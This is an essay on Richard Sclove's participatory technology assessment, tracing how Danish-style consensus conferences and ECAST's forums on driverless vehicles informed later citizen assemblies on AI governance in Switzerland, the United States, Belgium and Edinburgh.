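# Richard Sclove's participatory technology assessment and its use in proposals for governing AI

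## What Sclove proposed

Richard Sclove is an American writer on technology and democracy who argues that ordinary people, once briefed by experts, should help assess new technologies. He trained in nuclear engineering and political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded the Loka Institute, a non-profit that works to bring research and technology under democratic influence. In his prize-winning book *Democracy and Technology* (1995), he complained that a "covert politics" inside companies and government bureaucracies settles many of the most important questions about technology (quoted by Elon University). In 1997 he initiated the first American trial of the consensus conference, a Danish method in which about 15 laypeople question experts in public and then write an advisory report. Laypeople here means people who are neither experts on the topic nor representatives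 of an organised interest.

Thirteen years later, in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) argued for a national institution that would run such panels regularly. Technology assessment studies a technology's wider effects on society to inform decisions before the technology becomes entrenched. Sclove's standard example of what happens without it is the car, which gave Americans the mobility they wanted but also brought sprawl, traffic jams and dependence on imported oil. No public body was then responsible for examining such effects. In participatory technology assessment (pTA), laypeople learn about a technology, deliberate and report their judgment. Sclove wanted the United States to have both expert and participatory assessment.

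### The office that Congress closed

The United States once led the world in expert technology assessment. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and shut it down in 1995. The OTA's staff produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on an annual budget of roughly $31 million in 2009 dollars. They took advice from outside experts and from stakeholders, meaning representatives of organised interests such as companies, unions and environmental groups. Sclove thinks the OTA did rigorous work and gave good value (one study helped the government save more than $500 million), but he disagrees with the many people who wanted it back exactly as it was.

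One complaint was that the OTA worked too slowly. A report typically took about two years, and an internal review of 18 studies in 1993 found an average of 26 months, so some reports reached Congress after it had already decided. The OTA's defenders answer that staff gave interim advice when Congress was in a hurry, and that many studies addressed issues well before legislators were paying attention to them. Sclove agrees that many studies were far-sighted, but disputes that this helps when a report arrives after the vote.

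Sclove cares more about the OTA's claim to objectivity. Choosing which questions to study and which effects to count depends on values. OTA analysts treated efficiency, convenience and economic growth as goods that needed no defence. John Gibbons, who directed the agency, said it sometimes deliberately gave Congress an even number of policy options so that nobody could suspect it of favouring the middle one. Sclove accepts that analysts hold values, but he objects that the OTA's analysts did not say which ones they were using.

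Sclove thinks the same caution made the OTA weak on social and ethical effects. The ethics chapter took up 11 of the 218 pages in the agency's 1988 study of human genome research, and nothing of substance from it reached the executive summary, generally the only part that members of Congress or their staff read. The OTA also tended to study technologies one at a time. Sclove found that just one of its 41 publications in 1994 dealt reasonably fully with how several kinds of technology interact.

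Finally, the OTA had no regular way of finding out what laypeople would think. Daryl Chubin, a former staff member who read a draft of the 2010 report, called this charge "outrageous" because the agency consulted stakeholders constantly. Sclove uses a thought experiment to show that stakeholders and laypeople notice different things. Suppose a committee had assessed window screens, private cars and home air conditioning before they spread. The consumer representative would have asked about price and safety, the trade unionist about wages and the environmentalist about pollution. Nobody on the committee would have had a reason to ask whether neighbours would stop talking to one another. The political scientist David Guston agrees with Sclove about the OTA's record. In *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998), he concluded that the agency occasionally tried to widen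 participation but never managed to include the lay public regularly.

### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish method is based on an American one. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began convening medical experts to settle disputes over treatment and screening. The Danish Board of Technology, the Danish parliament's technology assessment agency, borrowed the format ten years later and, as Guston recounts, replaced the experts with laypeople.

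In Sclove's account, the Board picks a topic that worries the public and that parliament will soon take up. The topic should be broader than the toxicity of a single chemical and narrower than a national environmental strategy. A balanced steering committee oversees the process. A typical one might have an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the Board.

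The Board finds its panel by advertising in newspapers or sending invitations to a random sample of about 2,000 people. Anyone interested writes a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for wanting to take part. Between 100 and 200 people usually apply, and from these the Board chooses about 15 who together roughly mirror the population and who have no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it. The panel is varied and includes office workers and garbage collectors as well as graduates, but it is not a random sample, because every member chose to apply.

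The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members work with a neutral facilitator to discuss a background paper vetted by the steering committee and begin drafting questions. The Board chooses the expert panel only after this weekend, selecting scientists, specialists in ethics or social science, and stakeholders who can answer those questions. At the second weekend, the laypeople read more and refine their questions. The experts then prepare short answers in plain language. This sequence gives the laypeople a good deal of control over what the conference is about.

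The public forum lasts four days and takes place in the Danish parliament building, where journalists, politicians and the public can attend. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second, the panel cross-examines the experts together, pressing them where they disagree, and then dismisses them. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report. Board staff help with the typing and editing, but the panel has full control of the content. On the last day, the experts may correct only outright factual errors, and the panel presents its report of 15 to 30 pages at a national press conference. Although the process is called a consensus conference, members need not agree on everything, and reports often list the points on which they could not agree.

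These reports are purely advisory, but Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with some influence on Danish law. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices, and kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. The biotechnology company Novo Nordisk also re-evaluated its research strategy after a panel deplored the redesign of animals to suit factory farming and endorsed the use of genetic engineering to combat incurable disease.

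It is harder to say how much of this the panels caused. The best evidence comes from Danish legislators. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament, and several of them, as Sclove tells it, eagerly pulled conference reports down from their office shelves. Joss concluded that participation helps elected bodies assess technology but cannot replace their own assessment, and that it works better where civil society is strong and articulate. A 1991 European Commission study provides weaker evidence. It found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policy. By then the Board had held several conferences and paid for hundreds of local debates, but Denmark also differs from its neighbours in many other ways.

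Sclove lists 24 Danish consensus conferences between 1987 and 2005 and mentions in an endnote that there had been none since. Parliament had cut the Board's budget, and the Board now found the format too expensive.

The 1997 American trial suggests that a citizen panel can do its job in the United States, although no public body had asked for the result. Fifteen residents of the Boston area met at Tufts University to consider "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", on a budget of about $64,000. The organisers found nine of them by calling random telephone numbers and the other six through posters and community groups. They paid each member $100 a day but could not pay the experts to stay on, so they dropped the joint cross-examination. Guston and his students later interviewed 37 of the people involved, who agreed most widely that the panel had had no actual impact on policy. Several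 thought the topic too broad, and those from government pointed out that Congress had just passed its telecommunications law. Guston still counted the panel a success as a demonstration, which was all its organisers had set out to achieve.

### Why ask laypeople at all

Part of Sclove's argument is that people in a democracy deserve a say in new technologies, directly or through effective representation, because they live with the consequences and pay for the technologies through taxes and purchases. Someone could accept this and still think that elected politicians already provide that representation. The rest of Sclove's argument is about what panels add to the assessment itself.

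He expects laypeople to be better than experts at moral argument in public, partly because they have no professional reputation for neutrality to protect. His main example is a pair of studies of human genome research. The OTA's 1988 report identified the core issue as how to divide money between genome research and other biology. A Danish panel opened its report a year later with social and ethical concerns, and 14 of its 15 members asked for a law that would ban screening fetuses for conditions such as colour blindness in most circumstances. The OTA gave far more technical detail. Sclove reports a similar contrast from 2006, when a lay panel in Boston and a National Research Council committee both considered programmes that measure industrial chemicals in people's bodies. The panel proposed using the data to encourage the development of less toxic chemicals, an idea that researchers later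 judged "novel and important". Sclove admits that such comparisons involve subjective judgment and invites readers to look at the originals. The evidence is also limited to two cases that he chose.

Laypeople may also know things that experts do not. In the 1970s the Canadian judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the far north and heard nearly 1,000 Indigenous residents in 35 towns and settlements. According to a member of his staff, Inuit hunters improved the inquiry's understanding even of technical matters such as oil spills and how ice scours the seabed. This is a good argument for listening to people who live with a problem, but a weaker one for consensus conferences, because the hunters had spent their lives on the ice and the Board deliberately picks people with no special knowledge of the topic.

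Sclove also gives practical reasons. He thinks an early reading of informed public opinion can prevent expensive controversy, and that a publicised panel educates people well beyond its own members. It might also build a constituency, which the OTA lacked when Congress moved to cut its budget. Panels are also quick, taking 2 to 12 months from start to finish, compared with two years for the OTA. The scientist Andrew Maynard (2010), who reviewed the report in *Power to the people* on the day of its release, could not see how asking more people would make anything faster. Sclove replied in the comments that he had meant only the length of the project itself. He added that early participation might sometimes speed up the whole decision, by avoiding the decades of resistance that nuclear waste disposal has met, but that proving this might be impossible.

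Sclove more or less says himself that the time saving is limited. Panels finish sooner because they draw on existing expert knowledge and because nobody expects their conclusions to go through long peer review. Where the expert work is missing, someone has to do it first, and a panel that ends by asking for more research adds to the total time.

Sclove concedes several other problems. One or two laypeople on a committee of experts tend to stay silent. Powerful institutions can frame the question so that awkward issues never come up. Panels often stay within the range of opinion the organisers present, so the choice of experts is critical. They also usually overlook the combined effects of several technologies unless the organisers make this part of the panel's task. If no decision-maker takes notice, the participants may be frustrated or angry. Sclove had argued in 1995 that hearing from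 15 diverse citizens would be "a marked improvement over hearing from none", and that on especially important issues one could convene several panels or a larger one. This seems right, but it supports treating a panel's report as informed advice, not as the voice of the public.

### Three objections from Washington

Some members of Congress feared that lay panels would usurp their authority. Sclove dismisses this fear, arguing that no one has proposed giving the panels any power and that legislators who see lobbyists every day would hardly lose authority by also hearing from a group of well-informed citizens.

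Others thought the panels redundant, since Congress already holds public hearings. Sclove replies that hearings mostly give a voice to experts and organised interests. He thinks open meetings do no better, citing the August 2009 town halls on health care, where self-selected and often angry crowds shouted down discussion. By contrast, he writes, participants in a consensus conference "do not self-select" and organisers choose them at random. This is an overstatement, because by his own account of the Danish procedure, panel members volunteer and the organisers choose among them for balance. The method does keep organised groups from packing the room, which is what his reply requires, but it cannot remove the bias towards people who like taking part in such events.

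Sclove estimates that a US consensus conference, with 24 people meeting in one place, would cost $400,000 to $800,000. European ones cost $150,000 to $300,000; distances, hotels and media outreach account for the difference. An OTA study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million. A panel is therefore probably cheaper than an expert study, but the two produce different things, and a panel relies on expertise that someone else has paid for. Larger events cost much less per person. World Wide Views on Global Warming, which involved about 4,000 people in 38 countries in 2009, cost about $900 per participant, compared with $18,000 for a typical European consensus conference. However, its participants had one day together, while a consensus conference panel has seven or eight.

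### An agency or a network

Sclove set five criteria for a new American body. It should combine lay participation with expert analysis. It should be partly decentralised, so that it can work quickly and cheaply with others, and it should keep trying new methods. It should be strictly non-partisan, although a single project might usefully present rival moral positions side by side. It should also work openly and publish its results. He doubted that any existing institution could meet all five criteria, because those that advised Congress had no experience with lay panels.

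One option was for Congress to revive the OTA. A congressional agency would have standing from the first day and could time its studies to the legislative calendar. Reviving it would be legally easy, because Congress had cut off its funding in 1995 without repealing the law that created it, but politically difficult. A bill to restore the funding had died in committee in 2001, and in 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against funding a technology assessment centre inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Sclove also expected the staff of a revived OTA to remember what had happened to the first one and avoid experiments.

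The alternative was a network outside government, which he called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology, or ECAST. Science museums would host the panels and reach the public, universities would develop and evaluate the methods, and policy institutes would carry the results to decision-makers. ECAST could choose its own topics and work for federal agencies and states as well as Congress. Above all, it could start without anyone's permission. Sclove acknowledged that an outside body has to work harder to be heard, and after the experience of 1997 that looks like the main problem with the plan. He still judged the network more promising in the short run, and thought a congressional agency might follow or work alongside it.

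Sclove was not a neutral judge of the two, because he wrote the report "in support of launching" ECAST, according to *Richard Sclove*, a profile by the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University. ECAST's five founding partners included the consortium, the Loka Institute and the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, which published the report. Maynard, who had recently left the Wilson Center, welcomed the plan as an "exciting and innovative step forward" but had questions about its legitimacy, its funding and whether it would make any difference.

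Congress continued to expand expert assessment. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In 2019, at Congress's direction, the GAO opened a new office for science and technology, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. ECAST went ahead on its own. Its partners introduced it in April 2010 at the launch of Sclove's report, where the audience included people from the White House and Congress, according to ECAST's *History*.

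## How the model was carried over to AI

Sclove does not seem to have proposed lay panels on AI himself. He was writing about computing by 1995, when he worried that electronic networks would weaken local self-government. In a passage that Elon University quotes, he pictured "technorich cronies" lobbying senators online while their "technopoor neighbors" had no access. Twenty-five years after *Democracy and Technology* came out, the legal scholar Beth Simone Noveck asked Sclove to look back at the book and ahead another 25 years. The interview's summariser, not Sclove, placed the book "long before today's debate around AI ethics".

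Others have applied Sclove's model to AI, though some draw on his work much more than others. ECAST, the network he proposed, draws on it most, and the closest it has clearly come to AI is a set of forums on driverless vehicles. Most proposals for citizen panels on AI itself come from a separate movement for citizens' assemblies, which has some of the same origins.

### ECAST's method

ECAST runs meetings adapted from World Wide Views, the Danish Board of Technology's format for day-long meetings of about 100 people, rather than the consensus conferences that Sclove described at most length. It first used the format in 2012, for the American part of a global consultation on biodiversity. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (2021), by Kaplan, Farooque and other members of the network, describes the three-phase method that grew out of the next decade's projects. A project usually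 takes between 18 months and three years.

The first phase settles what the forum will be about. ECAST convenes focus groups of laypeople, with 10 to 15 members according to *Participatory Technology Assessment* by CSPO, the Arizona State University consortium that helped found ECAST, and 15 to 20 according to Kaplan and colleagues. Facilitators first give them almost no background and ask about their hopes and worries. They then introduce the issues that experts have written about, so that the organisers can see how far the experts' framing changes what people say. A workshop of experts and stakeholders then responds to the laypeople's concerns and helps to design the questions and briefing material. ECAST admits advocates to this workshop because it values a full range of positions more than neutrality.

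The second phase is the forum. ECAST recruits 80 to 100 people through email lists, the media, partner institutions and face-to-face canvassing, usually pays them $100, and tries to exclude anyone whose job or activism involves the topic. It uses census data as a guide and tries to include every main demographic group, but it does not claim that the participants statistically represent the population. Participants receive an information packet two weeks before the forum. At the forum, they sit at tables of 6 to 8 with a trained facilitator and go through several sessions, each consisting of a short video, a discussion, a group exercise and an individual worksheet. Cards on the table describe the views of experts and stakeholders and common worries from the focus groups. In some projects experts also answer questions, but they do not interact with the participants directly.

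In the third phase, ECAST's researchers analyse the worksheets, the written reasons, observers' notes from each table, and surveys from before and after the event. There is too much to analyse fully, so they present early results at a second workshop, where experts and stakeholders suggest what to examine more closely. The researchers then write reports and brief decision-makers.

Participants in this process have less power than members of a Danish panel. They do not cross-examine the experts or write the report, and the organisers set the agenda before they arrive, although the focus groups give other laypeople some influence over it. But many more people take part, in several cities, and the organisers can compare the results. Giving participants less power in order to include more of them is probably worthwhile if the aim is to find out which of several options informed people prefer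 and why, but it seems less so if the aim is to get the kind of unexpected argument that Sclove admired in the Danish panel on genome research.

ECAST also loses most of the speed that Sclove saw as an advantage of panels. Its projects take 18 months to three years, no less time than the OTA's studies took, and this matters a good deal for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

ECAST's record is also relevant to who should commission a panel on AI. In 2014 NASA worked with the network on forums in Boston and Phoenix about its plans to capture an asteroid. Participants almost unanimously preferred one of the two proposed methods, partly because it would help to defend the Earth from asteroids, and NASA chose it. Technical factors weighed heavily in that decision, so the forums may not have changed it. However, a NASA official said in 2018 that the participants' concern with planetary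 defence had influenced the creation of an office for it. Kaplan and colleagues admit that NASA's priorities had narrowed the questions.

A few years later ECAST took the opposite approach. Harvard scientists planning an outdoor experiment related to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth asked the network to run a deliberation on it. ECAST was wary of helping to win public acceptance for a contested project, so it held independent forums on such research in general and let participants reject it altogether. This gave the forums more legitimacy, but they informed no particular decision and had no traceable impact. Kaplan and colleagues regard this tension between independence and influence as unresolved. ECAST would face the same choice if an AI company invited it to run a forum on the company's next model.

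### The forums on driverless vehicles

As a first experiment, ECAST held focus groups in 2017 with a total of 23 people in Baltimore and the small city of Cumberland, Maryland, to find out whether laypeople would see driverless vehicles differently from experts. Without much briefing, the participants raised many of the issues that ECAST had found in the academic literature, along with some new ones. But they ranked the issues differently, and their worries went beyond what experts usually measure, such as lives saved and traffic avoided. ECAST has opened its projects with laypeople's concerns ever since.

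The full forums took place in 2019 as part of an international series led by Missions Publiques, a French non-profit that organises citizen deliberations. For *Our Driverless Futures* (2019), ECAST held day-long forums at the Museum of Science in Boston, the University of Maryland near Washington, and an Arizona State University campus near Phoenix. A forum in Buffalo, New York, that August brought the American total to 317 participants. The Charles Koch Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the project, and its partners included the carmaker Audi and the US Federal Highway Administration.

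The Greater Buffalo Niagara Regional Transportation Council (GBNRTC), a planning body of local governments and agencies, hosted the Buffalo forum. More than 250 people applied, and the organisers selected 100 for their varied backgrounds. According to GBNRTC's *Community Forum on Automated Mobility* (2019), 96 or 97 came (the report gives both figures). Of the 96 whose details it lists, 57 had at least a bachelor's degree and only 7 lived in a rural area, so ECAST is right not to claim statistical representation.

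The day moved from everyday experience to government. Participants first discussed how they travelled and what driverless vehicles might improve or make worse, and safety came up under both. They then said how comfortable they would be at each level of automation on the standard engineering scale, where they would allow testing, and what companies should be able to do with passengers' data. Next they compared four futures. The first three were privately owned driverless cars, fleets run by ride-sharing companies, and automated public transport. In the fourth, which let participants reject driverless vehicles, automation stopped at level 2, where a human still drives with some automated help, and public money was spent on the existing system.

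A session called "Who Decides?" came closest to the questions people now ask about AI in general. Participants considered six issues (privacy, infrastructure, equity, cybersecurity, safety and the environment) and said which decision-makers they trusted to handle each one. In the final session, which was local, Buffalo's participants designed their ideal driverless ride, and most wanted a small shuttle. Asked where such vehicles should run, 46 chose all roads, 21 a special lane, 12 private roads only and 3 highways only. In their local sessions, participants in Phoenix had divided a transport budget, those in Boston had redesigned a road, and those in Washington had discussed whether driverless vehicles should carry an attendant.

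Most people in Buffalo were comfortable with level 2 and less comfortable with higher levels. In *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (2021), Chng, Kong and colleagues found much the same across the wider series, using data from 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. People in every city were optimistic about driverless vehicles but trusted them less as automation increased. They preferred to see the technology in public transport and trusted national governments most to lead its introduction.

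The forums' briefing may have partly caused the fall in trust. Chng and colleagues suggest that presenting automation as a series of increasing levels made each level look harder and more dangerous than the one before. ECAST concedes that any briefing influences participants somewhat and uses its unbriefed focus groups as a check. A forum on AI would need the same check, probably even more, because AI experts disagree even about which risks the briefing should include.

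No government had promised to act on any of this. Buffalo's transport council, which had helped write the questions and run the local session, did use the results in its planning for automated vehicles. ECAST had designed the forums for transport planners, but elsewhere it found that companies were more interested. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that grants with fixed dates suit emerging technologies badly, because the issues and political opportunities change while the project is under way.

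### From vehicles to AI in general

Driverless vehicles are an application of AI, but the forums treated them as a form of transport. Participants could compare them with the buses and cars they already used, and public bodies were already responsible for roads and vehicle safety. General-purpose AI has no familiar equivalent that participants could compare it with, and no public body is already responsible for it.

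The projects that ECAST and CSPO list publicly include no forum devoted to general-purpose AI. The network did hold forums on the future of the internet, including online ones with 55 people in 2020. CSPO's *Reinventing Participatory Technology Assessment* (2024) reports that the network had involved more than 3,000 people in over 30 American cities by January 2024. It presents four recent projects, on nuclear waste, carbon removal, solar geoengineering and nuclear fusion. Kaplan and colleagues had named AI in 2021, along with climate change and genome editing, as an issue that needs a broad set of public values. The most likely reason that no AI forum followed is a lack of funding, since ECAST has mostly worked on subjects that an agency or foundation would pay for.

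In December 2020 the Day One Project, which collects policy ideas for new American administrations, published a proposal for a participatory technology assessment unit in the federal government. ECAST reported that the unit would be part of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre that advises the White House. The Association of Science and Technology Centers says the aim is to build capacity for such assessments across the executive branch. In an August 2023 letter that cited ECAST's work, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology urged President Biden to set up an office for "participatory public engagement".

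These proposals derive directly from Sclove's, and they concern technology in general. An agency with such a unit could commission a panel on AI and would be the obvious body to respond to its findings. That would fix the main weakness of the 1997 panel in Boston, which had no specific body to report to. But if a panel depended on one department, a new administration could end it after an election. A change of administration ended ECAST's project with the Department of Energy after five forums on nuclear waste had been designed and scheduled.

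### Assemblies on AI

*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) is a commentary on Democratic Inputs to AI, a project in which OpenAI had outside teams try out ways for the public to influence its models. It praises the teams' ingenuity and contrasts it with the older tradition of public participation in science, where organisers keep returning to focus groups, consensus conferences and other conventional methods. But it also finds that almost all of the teams built variations on Pol.is, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and a mathematical procedure then identifies points of consensus.

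OpenAI's project uses little of the Danish method. Voting on statements can include far more people than a consensus conference, but it gives them less chance to learn or change their minds, and a procedure designed to find consensus can leave out a minority's reasons. OpenAI also convenes the exercise, which is about its own models, and decides what to do with the answers.

Other proposals are based on the citizens' assembly, a body of residents, usually larger than a consensus conference and chosen by lottery, that deliberates and makes recommendations. CSPO counts assemblies as a form of participatory technology assessment, but people who propose them for AI have generally not relied on Sclove's work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Generative AI and Democracy @ iWORD 2022* suggested assemblies that would propose content policies for generative AI, which are rules about what such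 systems may produce. Its other options included giving people more ownership of the models that their data helps to build. The companies that write content policies would presumably have to respond to an assembly's proposals.

In 2023 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, called for a global assembly. A 2024 report by Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for a public voice in how organisations use data, set out five templates for global deliberation on AI. According to The Living Library's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, these include an assembly on AI, a series of dialogues around the world, a process that uses technology to gather collective intelligence, and the addition of AI to deliberations on other subjects.

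The choice among these templates largely depends on who can convene them. A single global assembly needs one organiser with enough money and standing to bring people together from everywhere, and no world government exists to receive its advice. Dialogues in many places can have many local hosts, each reporting to its own authorities. This has worked on a large scale. ECAST reports that 10,000 people in 76 countries took part in a World Wide Views meeting on a single day in June 2015. Technology might make such meetings cheaper, but the online forums ECAST held during the pandemic still needed facilitators and notetakers, and Kaplan and colleagues did not think they were a good substitute for meeting in person. Adding AI to an existing deliberation looks like the most modest template. It may also be the most practical, because a public body that has already asked for advice will be waiting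 for the result, but AI would get only part of the participants' time.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 continue in this line. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a Canadian essay series from 2025, recommends citizens' assemblies and civic technology (software for public participation) for governing AI. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, reports a talk that called for shared pools of data with rules on access, benefits for the people who contribute, and "participatory oversight reflecting community interests". The speaker argued that experts can tell us what is possible but that we also need public deliberation. Sclove would agree with that conclusion, but he would probably add that experts' accounts of what is possible already contain judgments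 about what matters, a complaint he had made about the OTA's work.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, people's consent to the use of their data. It proposes "collective consent assemblies", in which a group would deliberate about a use of data that each person now accepts alone with a click. It cites a study of how to make citizens' assemblies a permanent part of the European Union. If consent has its ordinary meaning here, such an assembly could refuse the use. That would be a much stronger power than Sclove ever asked for, since he assured Congress that lay panels would only advise.

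## What citizen panels on AI did and what became of their advice

Since 2023, organisers in the United States, Belgium and Switzerland have each brought together a panel of 40 to 60 residents to deliberate for several days about AI in general. Like the Danish panels, all three panels could only advise. None of their organisers appears to have worked from Sclove's proposal.

### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

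The Swiss assembly is the most recent and best documented of the three. It met over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lottery, designed and ran it. The AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for the assembly.

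The final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes how the assembly's 40 members were selected. The organisers sent a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to 7,000 people at random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to place themselves on the political right. The organisers therefore used a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to meet targets for age, sex, education and political position. This worked well for education, as graduates made up 44% of the respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the members. It worked less well for political position, as the right made up 11% of the respondents, 7% of the volunteers and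 only 8% of the members. The members also voted unusually regularly, a sort of bias that a lottery among volunteers cannot remove.

The questionnaire showed the organisers what respondents thought before anyone had deliberated. Some 87% had used an AI tool, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. More respondents trusted universities (57%) than technology companies (10%). Hacking and other malicious uses worried 81%, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

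On the first day, the AI Center's co-director, Marcel Salathé, explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of the federal parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a technology policy association, spoke on the second day. The members then worked in small groups to decide which issues mattered. By the end of the first weekend they had eight clusters of issues, which they merged and cut to five on the third day. On the last day they wrote proposals for each issue, some addressed to society and some to policymakers, and voted when they had to choose between drafts. The organisers publish no vote counts, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals were contested. The organisers count 20 proposals, but the English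 version of the report lists 19.

The members proposed that the federal government create a new office for AI and new technologies, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. They wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and unemployment insurance adapted to help people change careers. They also proposed a federally recognised label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. In their preamble, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

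In one proposal, the members asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together, so that Switzerland would not slide into an "all-AI" world. Sclove hoped laypeople would add ideas like this, which an expert committee on AI would be unlikely to think of. He made the same point with his thought experiment about air conditioning.

The members also asked for lasting funding for AI research. The possible recipients they named included EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. This is awkward because EPFL had convened the assembly, and an EPFL professor had given the main introduction to AI, which covered Swiss initiatives. The members may well have made this proposal anyway, since the survey had already found that people trusted universities most. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8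 out of 11. But participants cannot easily tell whether the choice of speakers has influenced them, and an organiser with no stake in research funding would have avoided the problem.

The members also said little about losing control of AI, apart from the line in the preamble, although most survey respondents were worried about it. They may have thought jobs and copyright were more urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about the most capable systems. Their silence may also reflect what they heard, since the organisers' list of the speakers' topics does not include loss of control. Sclove had warned that panels tend to stay within the range of opinion they hear.

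The organisers do not name any authority that had agreed to reply to the proposals. They call the proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate and say they will look for ways to use them in future initiatives. In the EPFL AI Center's announcement, *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hoped to extend the assembly to the whole of Switzerland.

### Two earlier panels

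The first national assembly on AI in the United States took place online over eight days in October 2023. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, convened it with the Center for New Democratic Processes, a non-profit. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang 2024) reports that the 40 members came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences interview with Zhang from before the event, describes a plan to survey a large random sample of adults and then use an algorithm to draw a balanced group from the volunteers. Members would receive a stipend for 40 hours of work and, if they needed them, a laptop, a fast internet connection and help with childcare.

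Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists gave evidence. The members discussed AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and government administrative data. They saw benefits in each but worried about wrong diagnoses, privacy and discrimination. More of them wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI responsible for harm than wanted to hold individual users responsible. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was at fault. They agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". Zhang planned to send a public report to policymakers. Brookings, a Washington research institute, hosted an event on the assembly, but no agency had asked for the advice.

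Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, and its foreign ministry hired three firms to run a citizen panel that year on how AI should develop in the EU. One of them, Missions Publiques, had also led the international forums on driverless vehicles. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) says that the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot, balancing the group for language, region, age, education and other traits. They deliberately included many young people, and 23 of the 60 were aged 16 to 24. Each member received 320 euros for three weekends, and only three dropped out.

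The members tried out 15 applications of AI, then chose their own themes and questioned experts about them. They produced nine "key messages". AI should help workers without replacing them, and a robot tax might pay for retraining. The EU should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules, and it should lead the search for global agreements. People should take part throughout important decisions, not merely approve them at the end. In war, the members could accept a machine making a decision if humans controlled the data it used and remained responsible for the result. Nearly all the members approved each message, while a few abstained or voted against. One person objected that the polluter-pays principle would mainly punish research, and others thought the panel knew too little about economics to say anything definite.

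The members asked for a response: "Now we expect decision makers to do their share of the work." At a ceremony on 25 May 2024, the Belgian government, EU institutions, companies and civil society gave feedback. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". The members had used the same phrase, but her repeating it did not commit the Commission to any action.

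### A stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh

The best-known recommendation in the University of Edinburgh's report of June 2026 is a citizens' assembly. The report came out of a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, as well as the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Most of them were not laypeople in Sclove's sense, and the event was closer to the stakeholder advice that the OTA used to collect than to a citizen panel.

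Its participants recommended that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with permanent funding. They also wanted sustained Scottish investment in AI skills, trusts that would share the gains from new data centres with local communities, and a legal requirement that any private use of Scottish health data benefit the public. Unlike a one-off panel, a standing assembly would have time to follow up its own advice. The request for a standing assembly is notable because it came from people who already have a voice in policy, but it does not show that the public wants one.

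### Who controlled the questions, witnesses and report

The Swiss and Belgian panels kept the Danish idea that laypeople should decide what to discuss. The Swiss members chose all five of their issues themselves. The Belgian organisers asked three broad questions, about how AI should develop, its risks and opportunities, and what Europe should focus on for the next five years, but let the members choose the themes. The American organisers chose in advance which uses of AI the members would consider, which gave the members less control but probably led to more specific answers.

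All three panels had less influence over witnesses than a Danish panel, whose questions determine which experts the organisers choose. The Belgian speakers did respond to points that members had raised, and an oversight committee of specialists in AI, deliberation and government met four times. Swiss members could question speakers, but the organisers' account does not suggest that they could call new ones. None of the organisers describes anything like the Danish joint cross-examination. This seems a serious loss for panels on AI, because much of what a layperson needs to know about AI is why the experts disagree.

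Panel members more often kept control of the text. The Swiss members approved the exact French wording of their proposals, watching the edits on a large screen. The Belgians also approved their own text, and the organisers added only a separate account of the method. In the United States, however, Zhang's team planned to write the report.

The panels also seem to have reached fewer people beyond their own members than the Danish public forums did. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and members said the low media interest surprised them.

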